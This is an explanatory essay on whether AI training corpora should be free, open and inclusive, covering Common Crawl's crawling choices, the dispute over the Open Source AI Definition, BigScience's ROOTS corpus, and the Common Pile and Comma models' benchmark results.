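# Should AI training data be curated for openness and inclusiveness?

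## What does it mean for training data to be free, open and inclusive?

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It learns grammar, facts, programming languages and turns of phrase from a corpus, a very large collection of text, so whoever assembles the corpus determines much of what the model can learn.

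Some people hold that training datasets should be as free, open and inclusive as possible, so that anyone may reuse the text, anyone may inspect it, and it covers all languages, peoples and points of view. This position combines at least half a dozen separate demands, and a developer can meet several of them without meeting the rest.

### From web crawl to training mixture

Training begins with pretraining, which *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester et al., 2025) describes as the stage where a model learns the structure of language and acquires broad knowledge of the world. Developers split the corpus into tokens (words or parts of words), and modern corpora contain trillions of them. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The penalty for each prediction is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so the penalty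 is near zero for a confident correct guess and large for a bad one. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to reduce the average penalty. Every token counts equally in that average, so a source that supplies 7% of the tokens gets 7% of the weight.

The result, a base model, continues whatever text it receives and doesn't reliably follow instructions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024) describes one common method, in which workers rank several answers to the same prompt and write ideal answers of their own, and developers then optimise the model towards the workers' preferences. People can make this data by hand, but a pretraining corpus is far too big for anyone to write, label or even read, so most of the argument about openness and inclusion concerns pretraining.

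Much of the raw material comes from Common Crawl, a small California nonprofit. Gil Elbaz, who had worked at Google, founded it in 2007 to give researchers and small companies the kind of web data that otherwise only search engine companies would have. Its crawler has visited web pages and saved copies since 2008, and anyone can download them for free. Baack put the archive at about 9.5 petabytes in mid-2023. He found that the makers of at least 30 of 47 text-generating models from 2019 to October 2023 had used a filtered version of it. Common Crawl supplied more than 80% of the tokens for OpenAI's GPT-3.

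Common Crawl's staff deliberately curate its data lightly and leave the filtering to users. For example, they keep hate speech in because a researcher who wants to measure hate speech in a particular country needs it.

What the sorting involves is easiest to see in a model whose makers wrote everything down. Soofi S is a German and English model that a German research consortium described in July 2026. In their report, Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, list every source, including the ones they considered and rejected. The work goes roughly like this:

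1. Extract the text from the web page. Even this step involves choices: ordinary extraction tools collapse the indentation of computer code, so the team used a code collection that someone had extracted with more care.
2. Identify the language and remove duplicates.
3. Filter for quality. Classifiers (programs that score documents) had already sorted the English web pages into tiers. For German crawl text the team kept only the top tenth by a score for educational quality.
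4. Mix. Each source gets a number of passes, or epochs. The best English tiers got several, the medium tier got zero, and one pool of good German web text got 8.4. In this way about 16 trillion tokens of first-phase text became a pool of 23 trillion.
5. Order. The first phase was broad. In the second, English web text fell from about 50% of the mixture to 36%, and German rose from 7.2% to 15.3%.

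All of this is curation, since any of the five steps can remove a text, and one text that remains can still count eight times as much as another.

### Two kinds of free, two kinds of open

"Free" training data can mean data that costs nothing or data that anyone may reuse. Common Crawl costs nothing to download, but a newspaper article in it still belongs to the newspaper. Anyone may reuse the words of a Victorian novel, but if it exists only on paper in one library, somebody has to pay to scan it.

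Open Knowledge's *The Open Definition*, a standard test for openness, defines "open" as meaning that "anyone can freely access, use, modify, and share for any purpose". A licence may add only conditions that preserve provenance and openness, such as requiring users to name the author or keep the same licence on altered versions. Version 2.1 treats "open" as a synonym of "free" in the sense of libre, but it also limits price. A copy may cost no more than a reasonable one-time charge for reproducing it, and the licence may not require fees or royalties.

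Kandpal and colleagues used version 2.1 of the Open Definition to select text for a corpus called the Common Pile. They accept Creative Commons attribution licences, permissive software licences such as MIT, and public domain text, where copyright has expired or never applied. They exclude two popular types of Creative Commons licence. Non-commercial licences don't allow use for "any purpose", because a company can't use the text in a product it sells, and no-derivatives licences don't meet the requirement that people can "modify" the text, because nobody may share an altered version.

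The education writer Stephen Downes disagrees with this boundary. In *Open Definition 2.0 released*, he argued that the previous version of the definition excludes non-commercial licences and, with them, most of the world's open content. He may well be right about how much it excludes. But the strict test is practical for a training corpus, because its makers cannot know who will train on it or what they will sell, and a single non-commercial document would restrict every later user who wants to respect its licence.

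The other meaning of "open" concerns publication rather than licensing. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) calls data "open" when the developer has published the data from every stage of training, so that outsiders can see what went in. Publishing most of the data is usually enough. Publishing only a list of web addresses usually qualifies too, provided others can largely rebuild the corpus from it, but the paper rates this as weaker because pages disappear and owners change their licences.

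Text can be open in either of these ways without the other. A company could train only on public domain books without disclosing which ones. Far more often, a corpus is public but its contents are not openly licensed. Dolma and FineWeb, two large web corpora that anyone can download, both carry an open licence called ODC-By. Kandpal and colleagues point out that this licence covers only the collection. It doesn't by itself permit reuse of the text, because the copyright in each document stays with its author. They also warn of "license laundering", where someone reposts a work they don't own under a licence they had no right to grant. They dropped several well-known sources because they couldn't be confident that the copyright holder had chosen the licence.

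Training data published without permission is also at risk of being taken down. The Pile, a corpus that the research group EleutherAI published for anyone to study, drew takedown demands under US copyright law.

### The dispute over "open source" AI

These two meanings conflicted when the Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the definition of open source software, tried to define open source AI. Version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition, published in October 2024, requires developers to release the model's parameters and training code. For the data, they need only provide "data information", a complete description of what they used, how they obtained and filtered it, and where others can get whatever is available. The description must let a skilled person "build a substantially equivalent system".

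The Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI lets developers withhold some training data. Its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* distinguish open data, public data that anyone can view while it stays online, data that others can obtain (perhaps for a fee), and data that nobody may share, such as patient records. All four are acceptable. The *Answers* argue that open source AI could not otherwise exist in medicine, and that a developer may be sure of their right to train on a text but not of their right to share it with someone in another country. All Things Open, defending the definition, notes that EU law has exceptions that allow training on copyrighted works but not redistributing them. If open source developers had to publish all their data, they would have to do without text that their closed competitors lawfully use.

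FOSS Force's *Will Partnership With Eclipse Help OSI Come to Its Senses* collected several critics' objections to this in November 2024. The security writer Bruce Schneier argued that the training data is the source code of a neural network, so a definition that permits secret data makes no sense. Bruce Perens, who wrote the original open source definition, would have applied that definition to both the software and the data.

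The main question is whether training data plays the same role for a model as source code does for software. The Open Source Initiative says it doesn't. Programmers write the Linux kernel line by line and can rebuild it exactly, whereas even a model's creators struggle to repeat a training run, and people who modify a model don't necessarily need its data. This argument has some merit. Slides from the OSPO Alliance (2025) record the opposite complaint, that the definition demands too much, because people have made thousands of variants of Meta's Llama without even the training code.

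But finding out what is in a model is different from changing it, and Soofi S is a good test case. Its makers had mixed in paraphrased "training" questions from 25 standard benchmarks, the exams that developers use to compare models. Four of those benchmarks were meant only for testing, but each had a single published file with a label such as "train". The team's own monitoring showed nothing odd. Droste and colleagues report that outsiders found the problem by inspecting the data itself, and that the team then withdrew the affected scores. A written description would have listed "training splits of 25 benchmarks", and everyone involved would have believed it. For anyone who wants to know what a model was trained on, this is a fairly strong argument for the critics.

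It doesn't help the hospital that can't publish its records, however, and nobody seems to have an answer that satisfies both camps. In *Squaring the Circle of Open Source AI without Data*, a contributor to the Open Source Initiative's forum proposed a compromise that would require the data to be public, as Common Crawl is, without requiring open licences. The Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free software projects, objected that the definition came too soon, when there were hardly any systems to examine. A year later, Perens and another early critic, Amanda Brock of the industry body OpenUK, told FOSS Force (2025) that they hadn't changed their minds. The Open Source Initiative has now held the first of a series of meetings about the definition's future, according to its *Open Source AI Salons* (2026).

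Soofi S meets the Open Source AI Definition but fails a stricter European proposal, which requires that others be free to redistribute every training token. Its makers say it fails because of one source, Genios, a commercial archive of 193 million articles from 916 German newspapers and trade journals. The consortium paid for a licence that forbids redistributing the text. Genios makes up 1.3% of the first-phase tokens, and Droste and colleagues say all the other data is publicly obtainable.

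Being obtainable is a weaker standard than being redistributable, though. About half of the first-phase tokens come from three collections that Nvidia built from Common Crawl pages, some of them rephrased by language models. According to Kandpal and colleagues, only a small fraction of web content carries an open licence. The share of the corpus that isn't open is therefore probably closer to a half than to a hundredth if "open" means meeting the Open Definition rather than being obtainable.

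### Inclusive of what, and representative of what?

"Inclusive" is defined even more loosely, since no one has written a definition that became a focus of debate. A corpus can include many languages, many groups of people, or many kinds of content. A corpus containing only legislation and press releases in all the official languages of the European Union would be multilingual, but nearly everyone represented in it would be an official. Common Crawl includes many kinds of content, including hate speech, but it leans heavily towards English.

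A change that makes training data more inclusive of some people can make it less inclusive of others. The reference recipe that the Soofi team started from gave 5% of its tokens to a mixture of many languages other than English. The team raised that share and gave it all to German, which benefited German speakers but removed the small share that the other languages had.

People often say "representative" instead, which sounds more exact. It isn't, until someone names the population that the corpus should represent. Take an invented world with three languages and a corpus that a developer has built from them:

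| Language | Share of the corpus | Share of web text | Share of living speakers | Equal weight per language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 90% | 40% | 33.3% |
| B | 10% | 9% | 10% | 33.3% |
| C | 10% | 1% | 50% | 33.3% |

Language C's share of the training data is ten times its share of web text but only a fifth of its share of living speakers. Language B's share nearly matches both baselines but is far too small if every language deserves the same weight. The arithmetic is correct in each case, and more data would not settle which baseline is right. That depends on what the model is for and on what one thinks its makers owe to whom. Droste and colleagues use yet another baseline when they call German underrepresented relative to its "economic and scientific weight". By that standard, many languages with more speakers than German would rank below it.

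The amount of available text also limits the choice. Suppose the web in this invented world holds 5 trillion tokens, 50 billion of them in C, and the corpus needs 1 trillion. Keeping C at its present 10% of the corpus already requires using every C document twice. Matching C's share of speakers would require using each one ten times or filling the gap with machine translation. The Soofi team both repeated documents and used machine translation for German, even though German is not a small language.

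Even the web-text column is less reliable than it looks, because "share of web text" in practice means share of the text some crawler found. Nobody knows how much text the web holds, and Common Crawl's main engineer told Baack that he loses more faith in his understanding of it every year.

### Why even an unfiltered corpus is curated

Common Crawl is reluctant to remove content, but rules still determine which pages its crawler collects. In August 2023 its database listed about 25 billion web addresses. A monthly crawl fetches only three to five billion, so most addresses are left for a later crawl or never fetched. The main criterion for choosing among them is a score called harmonic centrality. A website's score is the sum of 1/*d* over all other sites, where *d* is the number of links one must follow to get from the other site to this one. A site with ten others linking to it directly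 and a hundred more at two steps' distance scores 10 + 50 = 60 from those. A village association's site, with two direct links and six at two steps, scores 2 + 3 = 5. The crawler is more likely to visit sites with higher scores, and it saves more of their pages.

The staff chose this measure because it resists spam better than the alternatives, and they limit the size of each crawl because they think a crawl ten times as large would mostly add junk. Both choices are sensible, but Baack observes that they make sites belonging to digitally marginalised communities less likely to be included. Some large sites, including The New York Times and Facebook, also block the crawler. Because the crawler runs on servers in the United States, multilingual sites may serve it their English versions. Even the full, unfiltered archive is therefore shaped by link counts, a page limit and the location of the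 servers.

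## Why would anyone want training data to be as open and inclusive as possible?

Someone's choices shape every corpus, so people who want open and inclusive ones have to explain why their choices are better. They have offered five main arguments, each of which combines a factual claim that evidence could overturn with a value judgement that evidence can't settle.

| Argument | Claim about facts | Judgement of value | Conclusion |
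|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability | Outsiders can study and correct a model only if they can see its data | People whom a model affects are entitled to check it | Developers should publish their corpora |
| Access | If text is expensive to license, only large firms can train strong models | A few firms should not control the technology | Training text should be a commons |
| Fairness | A model works worse for people who are missing from its corpus | It should work about equally well for everyone | Corpora should cover many languages and groups |
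| Representation | Models will carry the values in their corpora into the future | Every people and viewpoint deserves a voice in that future | Corpora should include as many viewpoints as possible |
| Contrast | A model can't recognise error or hatred if its corpus contains none | Recognising them is worth the risk of learning to produce them | Corpora should keep some bad text |

A published corpus entirely in English could satisfy someone who cares only about accountability, as could a secret one in 500 languages for someone who cares only about fairness. Anyone who wants data that is free, open and inclusive needs several of the arguments to hold, and some of them conflict.

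### Accountability and access

In June 2024 Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, and EleutherAI brought together 30 researchers and practitioners to agree on how to build open training datasets. *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (Baack, Biderman and colleagues, 2025) lists the seven principles that came out of the meeting: competition between developers, accountability, less harm and more attention to people's preferences, diversity, reciprocity, cooperation with like-minded projects, and long-term preservation.

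Advocates of open training data argue that accountability depends on it. Google was fairly open about the data behind its T5 model, as Meta was about the first LLaMA, but the leading companies now disclose very little, partly because they fear copyright lawsuits. This leaves researchers, auditors and affected people without the information they need to understand the models.

The weak point in this argument is the word "only", because anyone can question a finished model and record its mistakes without seeing the training data. But such tests are much better at showing that a model gets something wrong than at showing why. Some research also requires changing the data, training again and comparing the two models, which outsiders can't do without the corpus. Outsiders found the benchmark questions in Soofi S because they could look at the data. Still, nobody can read trillions of tokens, so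 publication mainly helps people who already know what to search for. A critic could also accept all of this and reject the value judgement, arguing that a company owes the public a safe product but not the data used to make it.

One argument for open training data is that it would let more people build models. Baack and colleagues say that smaller developers worry more about legal exposure, which a transparent open dataset would reduce. *BLOOM* (2022), the paper on a multilingual model built by volunteers from many countries, argues that developers' choices shape people's lives much as regulations do, but nobody consults the public about them. It also reports that before the project began, EleutherAI was the only non-corporate group outside China developing large language models.

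Text makes a good commons because one developer's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else. That also means the largest firms can use it. Free text removes the advantage of exclusive licences, but those firms keep their advantage in computing power. BLOOM's makers could train their model only because a French public grant gave them time on a supercomputer. The cost of text is therefore one barrier among several, and another is limited access to scans of old books. Google, working with libraries, scanned a large share of the world's digitised books, and Baack and colleagues report that outsiders can't get unrestricted bulk access even to all the books Google believes are in the public domain.

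### Fairness, and who benefits

People without good internet access produce little digital text. Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues (2022), in *BigScience*, call the result a "data divide" and argue that a model built on this partial record reinforces its inequalities. Baack and colleagues say that voice and text datasets dramatically under-represent more than 99% of the world's languages, variants and dialects, as well as people of colour and gender-diverse communities.

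That figure describes only the data, though, and the argument also assumes that less text leads to worse service. This is plausible, but establishing it requires measurements of performance, which neither paper provides. More text may also not be enough. Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues (2023), in *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus*, cite an audit of multilingual web datasets which found that collections assembled without speakers of the languages differed greatly from what their makers had intended.

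Another objection is that a people's language can be included in a corpus without benefiting them. A company could use a free collection of Yoruba text to build a product, then sell that product to Yoruba speakers. A model that handles a minority's language well can translate a doctor's instructions, but it can also help a hostile government read the minority's messages. Akiki and colleagues borrow the term "helicopter research" for projects in which a few outside institutions direct and own the resources they build from other people's languages. In *Data Governance in the Age of Large-Scale Data-Driven Language Technology*, Jernite, Rogers and colleagues (2022) report that participants in their project, especially those with ties to Africa and South-East Asia, warned that fully open data could enable exploitation.

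The objection succeeds against anyone who treats being in the training data as the benefit itself. It doesn't defeat the fairness argument altogether, because a model that can't handle someone's language is no use to them in that language. The objection adds a demand for control over the data and a share of the proceeds, and control can conflict with openness. Baack and colleagues, who favour open datasets, mention projects that restricted access because the people in the data asked them to.

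### Writing for the AIs

The argument from representation is easiest to find among writers. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *You Should Write More Online*, argues that people who stop publishing are erasing their facts, values and preferences from future language models. Gwern would pay to get his website into training corpora. He also expects earlier text to matter more than later text, because developers will use today's models to generate training data for their successors. The economist Tyler Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution, quoted the passage in *The wisdom of Gwern, why should you write?* (2024). A few months later Cowen (2025), in *If You Are Reading This, AI, Please Be Kind*, told readers to count AIs as part of their audience. The HeraldNet version advises them to make their writing free to read, which links this argument to the one for openness.

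Daily Nous' *Influential Ideas in an AI Era* (2026) quotes Craig Warmke of Northern Illinois University, who finds it hard to understand an academic who would rather have $100 than influence over widely used models. In the comments, Richard Y Chappell argued that even people who wish language models didn't exist have reason to want better-trained ones in the meantime. An anonymous commenter replied that an opponent of Prohibition might want its agents to do their jobs as badly as possible.

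A text's influence on what a model learns about a subject depends more on its share of the writing on that subject than on its share of the whole corpus, because the model predicts each token from the text before it. An essay of 3,000 tokens in a corpus of 15 trillion supplies only one token in every five billion. But if it is one of only 20 documents of similar length that discuss some village's irrigation system, it supplies a twentieth of what the model has to go on for that subject. Gwern's *Writing for LLMs So They Listen* similarly advises writers to avoid politics and news, which many others cover, and to record personal incidents, tacit knowledge, and cultures that have written little down.

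For well-covered subjects, the sceptics have the better case. Andrew Richmond, another commenter at Daily Nous, pointed out that Cowen's ideas reach language models mainly through the many people who cite and debate him, so a writer who wants to influence models should aim to convince humans. Text in the training data can also have almost no effect outside its own setting. Gwern notes that models have been trained on the Harry Potter novels but never advise anyone who is late for work to travel by the Floo Network, the wizards' system of fireplaces.

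Post-training weakens the link further. In Astral Codex Ten's *Writing For The AIs*, Scott Alexander expects that a good essay for atheism would not make future models more atheist, because companies will train them to be neutral on a subject as sensitive as religion. Without that training, the essay would have little effect on a model that simply averaged its corpus, which contains millennia of other writing on the subject. A model that reasoned the matter out for itself would soon get beyond anything the essay could teach it. Patrick Lin, at Daily Nous, worried that a company could tune its model never to mention research that its owner dislikes, and that the researcher might never find out. David Wallace answered that search companies already have the technical ability to do most of this.

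This means that a right to be in the corpus is much weaker than a vote, though the corpus still matters because post-training works with a model that pretraining has already shaped. The blogger Sean Goedecke writes partly so that models will pass his ideas on to other readers, but he thinks that writing to shape a model's personality is pointless. His position seems about right on this evidence.

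Minority views can also disappear from a model's answers even when they are in its training data. Suppose 95 of every 100 passages on a disputed question answer A and five answer B. If a model gives A the probability *p* and B the probability 1 − *p*, its average penalty is −0.95 log *p* − 0.05 log(1 − *p*), which is lowest when *p* = 0.95. A base model trained on this corpus would therefore tend to reproduce the split. It would give B one time in twenty if it sampled its answers with those probabilities, but never if the developer made it always give its most likely answer.

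A model can still express a minority view when the context calls for it. As one reader of Astral Codex Ten observed, a model will write as an atheist when it is continuing an atheist's text. Including a minority's writing therefore helps a model express that minority's views when someone asks for them, but doesn't guarantee those views a share of the default answer. An uncurated corpus favours whoever wrote the most. People who want fair representation will have to give some texts extra weight or correct the balance in post-training, so they still have to choose a baseline.

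The value judgement is also open to dispute. Alexander separates the basic rules of a liberal society, such as freedom and fairness, from the ways of life that people choose within those rules. An AI would already need the basic rules before it thought of consulting anyone's writing, and the chosen ways of life are by definition not to be imposed on others. He admits he doesn't know how much he wants his "dead hand" to shape his descendants' lives.

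### Learning from bad examples

The last argument is intuitive, since a teacher who has never seen a forged signature may not spot one. Common Crawl gives a similar reason for keeping hate speech, but its reason concerns researchers who study the data, not models that train on it. Gwern comes closer to the argument when he advises writers to record plausible wrong answers and explain why they are wrong.

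He adds that the label should come first. A model that reads "the capital of Australia is Sydney" and finds the correction two sentences later has already had to predict the error as if it were true. If the text introduces the error as a common mistake, the model learns to expect it in that setting. This is advice rather than an experimental result, but it follows from how pretraining works. It also narrows the argument, because training rewards a correct prediction of a racist sentence as it would any other, so unlabelled abuse teaches a model to produce abuse. Experiments with toxic text have begun to test whether such text also teaches the model to recognise abuse, and whether developers can then train it not to produce any. A corpus without slurs could still contain histories of racism, so removing abuse needn't remove all knowledge of it.

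### BigScience puts the arguments into practice

*BLOOM* came out of BigScience, which *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) calls the first large open-source collaboration to train open models of this kind. BigScience began with conversations between Thomas Wolf of the AI company Hugging Face and the organisations behind Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer. The project ran from early 2021 to May 2022. More than 1,200 people registered, and Akiki and colleagues traced direct contributions to 365 of them. The participants wrote an ethical charter centred on openness, responsibility, diversity and inclusion, and set out to avoid what they called a "train first, ask questions later" approach.

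Their corpus, ROOTS, holds 1.6 terabytes of text in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. The organisers began with eight of the world's most widely spoken languages. They then widened Swahili to the whole Niger-Congo family, and Hindi and Urdu to the Indic languages, on the advice of language communities. Any group of three or more fluent speakers could add another language if they promised to choose the sources and guide the processing.

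Participants selected and documented the sources for 62% of the corpus by hand. Many did so at hackathons with groups such as Masakhane, a network of African language researchers. The other 38% came from OSCAR, a collection that others had extracted from Common Crawl. Laurençon and colleagues say they used OSCAR because the project was about a third short of the text it needed to make good use of its computing time, and because a model trained without web text would have been hard to compare with earlier ones.

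Even there, people made the decisions that developers usually leave to a single automatic rule. Native speakers set the filters for each of 13 languages, so the filters removed 5.2% of the Basque documents and 48.8% of the Bengali ones. For the filter against pornographic spam, speakers drew up word lists under instructions to leave out insults, words with medical or everyday uses, and all words for race or sexual orientation. Participants also caught mistakes by using a tool that displayed the effect of each step. On one source, a rule for deleting repeated menus had also deleted most of the articles, because the same articles appeared at several addresses. Correcting the rule raised the yield from 7 megabytes to 134. Participants missed other mistakes, including a software bug that restricted the code from GitHub to programs under the GPL family of licences.

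ROOTS included far more languages than most corpora of its time, but in very unequal amounts. English makes up 30%, Simplified Chinese 16% and French 13%. The sizes listed in *BLOOM* show that the 22 Niger-Congo and Mande languages, nearly half of the human languages in the corpus, together supply about 0.43 gigabytes, or less than 0.03% of the total. Chitumbuka, a language of southern Africa, has about 170 kilobytes, roughly the length of a novella, while English has 485 gigabytes. Volunteers could choose to include a language but couldn't create the text it lacked. Laurençon and colleagues concede that relying on digitised sources still favours "privileged voices and language varieties", and that it is next to impossible to find everyone in a web crawl and ask for consent.

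The project's most original idea, proposed by Jernite and colleagues, was an international Data Stewardship Organization to control the data afterwards. The people who provide data, the institutions that host it and the developers who use it would make decisions together. Providers and hosts would sign agreements on what the data may be used for. The proposal lists values that can conflict, including equal access to language technology, a community's right to control whether its language enters public resources, and a share in the profits.

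BigScience had not fully set up this organisation when training began, but it asked some providers for permission, including the newspaper *Le Monde*, and kept its sources separate so that it could treat each one differently. The *BLOOM* paper says the project could distribute 223 of the 498 components of ROOTS, given their licences, privacy risks and agreements with custodians. Researchers could apply to work with the rest. The accountability argument would have favoured publishing everything, but the project held some data back out of respect for the people in it.

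### What became of the approach

*The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* describes BigScience as an inspiration for every later open-source language model project, and *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025) credits it with pioneering governance and licensing norms. One of those norms was the Responsible AI License, which lets developers forbid particular uses. About 40,000 software and model repositories had adopted it by early 2025, although a licence with such restrictions does not meet the Open Definition. A follow-up project, BigCode, lets programmers check whether its dataset contains their code and ask to have it removed.

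Selecting sources by hand did not become the normal way to build a corpus. FineWeb and the similar RefinedWeb, for example, draw entirely on Common Crawl. The labour involved probably explains much of this. BigScience had no legal entity, so it couldn't pay contributors or buy licences, and Akiki and colleagues doubt that it would have achieved what it did without the staff Hugging Face lent it. Only 24 participants answered a survey, in which they liked the project's openness and criticised the dominance of English in its working life.

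Many of the same ideas appear as advice in the Mozilla and EleutherAI recommendations. Baack and colleagues tell dataset builders to work with local communities to find sources, to avoid relying on machine translation for small languages, to say what they mean by "high-quality" text, and to give something back, as the makers of the Common Pile did when they sent their transcripts of YouTube videos to the channels concerned.

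The recommendations on openness are more modest than their title suggests. They propose that some datasets shouldn't be open to everyone, with open access for public domain text and tighter control for personal material such as recordings of living singers. They also call for builders to remove people's data on request, while acknowledging that this weakens accountability, because if the corpus keeps changing, an auditor can no longer confirm that the published version is the one that trained the model.

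## Can a capable model be built only from text that anyone may reuse?

For several years, researchers who wanted to study a language model alongside its training data often used the Pile. EleutherAI published it around the end of 2020, with roughly 800 gigabytes of text from 22 sources, including medical papers, computer code and online discussions. In announcing its successor, Kandpal and colleagues recall that nobody had previously published their own pretraining corpus anywhere near that size.

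One of the 22 sources was Books3, a collection of books from file-sharing networks, many of them still in copyright. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) reports that the Pile went offline after critics objected to its copyrighted works, above all Books3. Other published collections have also shrunk. Zingg and colleagues cite RedPajama, a public corpus that no longer includes its books because of reported copyright infringement, and a Finnish news archive whose licence for full texts ended in February 2025. Meta also trained the first three generations of its Llama models on Books3, according to *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), but its corpus could not be taken offline because Meta never published it.

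EleutherAI and its partners spent two years on a replacement that could stay online, and released it in June 2025 as the Common Pile v0.1. They also wanted to find out whether text that anyone may reuse is enough to train a good model, which many people doubted.

### Checking the licences

The Common Pile holds about 7.6 terabytes of text from 30 sources. To be included, text had to meet the Open Definition, which is hard to apply. Kandpal and colleagues describe notices such as "Licensed under MIT-ish terms", and others that reserve all rights and grant a Creative Commons licence in the same line. Many sites display their licence as an image, which text-processing tools miss. Public domain works are even harder to check, because public domain status differs between countries and only a minority of these works carry a machine-readable mark.

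License laundering, the reposting of works under false licenses, makes even a clear notice unreliable. It led the team to reject OpenAlex, a large index of scholarly papers, and YouTube Commons, a collection of video transcripts. To replace YouTube Commons, they picked more than 2,000 YouTube channels by hand and transcribed 1.1 million videos. For web pages, they searched 52 Common Crawl snapshots for Creative Commons notices. Because a notice may cover only a single photograph on a page, they manually checked the 1,000 sites with the most text, and only 537 passed.

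They also excluded text written by language models. Other developers use a lot of it, but nobody has established whether anyone can openly license the output of a model trained on unlicensed text.

Some doubtful text will have got through anyway. A government report in the public domain may quote a copyrighted book, for example, and owners can change their licences after someone has collected the text. Better checking also wouldn't solve the problem of attribution. Many open licences require users to credit the author, which is simple for someone who passes on the dataset, but there is no reliable way to trace a model's sentence back to the documents that influenced it.

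Cleaning removed about three quarters of the bytes and left 1.8 terabytes. Most of the loss was computer code, which shrank from 4.8 terabytes to 260 gigabytes because the team kept only well-documented files in 15 common languages and formats. They then trained a small model on each of the larger sources separately and found little relation between a source's size and its usefulness. Patents made up 36% of the cleaned text, for instance, but a patent's wording is repetitive and unlike ordinary language. The team therefore gave each source its own number of passes, up to six, in a training run of 1 trillion tokens. These are some of the sources:

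| Source | Cleaned text | Passes | Share of training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| US patents | 661 GB | 0.25 | 4.1% |
| Computer code | 260 GB | 2 | 13.0% |
| Research papers (all fields) | 183 GB | 6 | 27.4% |
| Medical papers (PubMed) | 147 GB | 1 | 3.7% |
| Stack Exchange questions and answers | 90 GB | 6 | 13.5% |
| US court decisions | 77 GB | 1 | 1.9% |
| Creative Commons web pages | 58 GB | 6 | 8.7% |
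| Wikipedia and its sister sites | 57 GB | 6 | 8.6% |
| Books from before 1929 (one of several collections) | 46 GB | 1 | 1.2% |
| YouTube transcripts | 19 GB | 1 | 0.5% |
| News | 0.25 GB | 6 | 0.04% |

The cleaned corpus contains about 460 billion tokens, assuming about four bytes per token. FineWeb, a large English web corpus, is about 40 times as large, with more than 18.5 trillion tokens according to *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026).

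### How good is the text?

To compare the Common Pile with other corpora, Kandpal and colleagues trained a series of models that differed only in their data. Each had 1.7 billion parameters and trained on 28 billion tokens. Three of the rival corpora also aimed to contain only reusable text:

- KL3M consists almost entirely of government documents, because its makers don't accept share-alike licences, which require anyone who adapts a work to release the result under the same terms.
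- The Open License Corpus draws on 12 sources and is about a ninth of the Common Pile's size.
- Common Corpus is about as large as the Common Pile but covers more languages, so it has much less English.

The others were the Pile, FineWeb and OSCAR, a web corpus with relatively little filtering. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on five of the tests. ARC contains school science questions, and MMLU contains exam questions from many academic subjects. The other three test everyday common sense. In HellaSwag, for example, the model picks the most plausible continuation of an ordinary scene, and PIQA covers practical tasks with physical objects.

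| Training data | ARC | MMLU | HellaSwag | PIQA | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL3M | 31.8 | 26.3 | 29.9 | 58.2 | 26.8 |
| Open License Corpus | 33.1 | 27.5 | 33.8 | 59.4 | 27.7 |
| Common Corpus | 34.2 | 27.0 | 33.6 | 61.0 | 26.4 |
| Common Pile (cleaned and weighted) | 38.0 | 29.5 | 39.9 | 65.8 | 29.6 |
| The Pile | 37.0 | 27.8 | 35.8 | 66.8 | 31.5 |
| OSCAR | 35.4 | 27.6 | 40.8 | 69.7 | 32.1 |
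| FineWeb | 38.0 | 29.1 | 48.2 | 73.4 | 33.6 |
| Guessing | about 25 | 25 | 25 | 50 | 20 |

The Common Pile clearly beats the other openly licensed corpora. It also ties with FineWeb for the top score on ARC and leads by 0.4 points on MMLU, where every model is within five points of guessing. It trails by much more on HellaSwag (8.3 points) and PIQA (7.6 points).

A later test with longer training was less favourable. Nezhurina, Raj and colleagues (2025), in *open-sci-ref-0.02*, trained models of four sizes on 300 billion tokens from each of nine corpora. At every size, the Common Pile and the English part of Common Corpus scored below all the curated corpora with mixed or unspecified licences. The largest models, with 1.7 billion parameters, averaged 50% over 11 tests when trained on the Common Pile, 47% on Common Corpus and 57% on FineWeb-Edu, the part of FineWeb that a classifier judged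 most educational. FineWeb-Edu also led the Common Pile by 12 points on the harder ARC science questions and 14 on the easier ones. The Common Pile's advantage in science therefore seems to hold over ordinary web text but not over web text filtered for educational content.

### The Comma models and the cost of repetition

Small models are useful for comparing data but make poor assistants, so Kandpal and colleagues also trained two models with 7 billion parameters, called Comma, on 1 trillion and 2 trillion tokens. They compared these with models of the same size and training length. After 1 trillion tokens, Comma averaged 54.7% over 11 tests, against 53.4% for Llama 1. After 2 trillion, it averaged 57.4%, above Llama 2 at 55.8% but below DeepSeek's model at 58.8%.

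On average, a model trained without Books3 or any other unlicensed text did slightly better than models trained on it. Much of this lead is due to programming. On HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, the first Comma model scored 36.5% and Llama 1 scored 19.9%. Without the two programming tests, the first Comma model averaged 58.9% and Llama 1 averaged 59.9%, while the second Comma model averaged 60.6% and Llama 2 averaged 62.1%. Comma was ahead on MMLU in both comparisons, but about 12 to 14 points behind on HellaSwag. This is a respectable result for text that anyone may reuse, though Llama 1 and 2 were already two years old when Comma appeared.

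Reaching 2 trillion tokens took a lot of repetition. Based on the sizes and passes that the team lists, the 1-trillion-token run contained only about 315 billion unique tokens. For the longer run, the team used the same recipe twice. The recipe included six passes over sources such as the open textbooks in its main phase and two more in a final phase on high-quality text, so the longer run used each of these sources 2 × (6 + 2) = 16 times.

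Each repetition of a text teaches a model less than the one before, because the model has already learned most of what it can from it. Repetition also makes the model more likely to memorise passages word for word. But if a developer has no new good textbooks left, a fifth pass through the old ones may teach a model more than a first pass through another few million patents.

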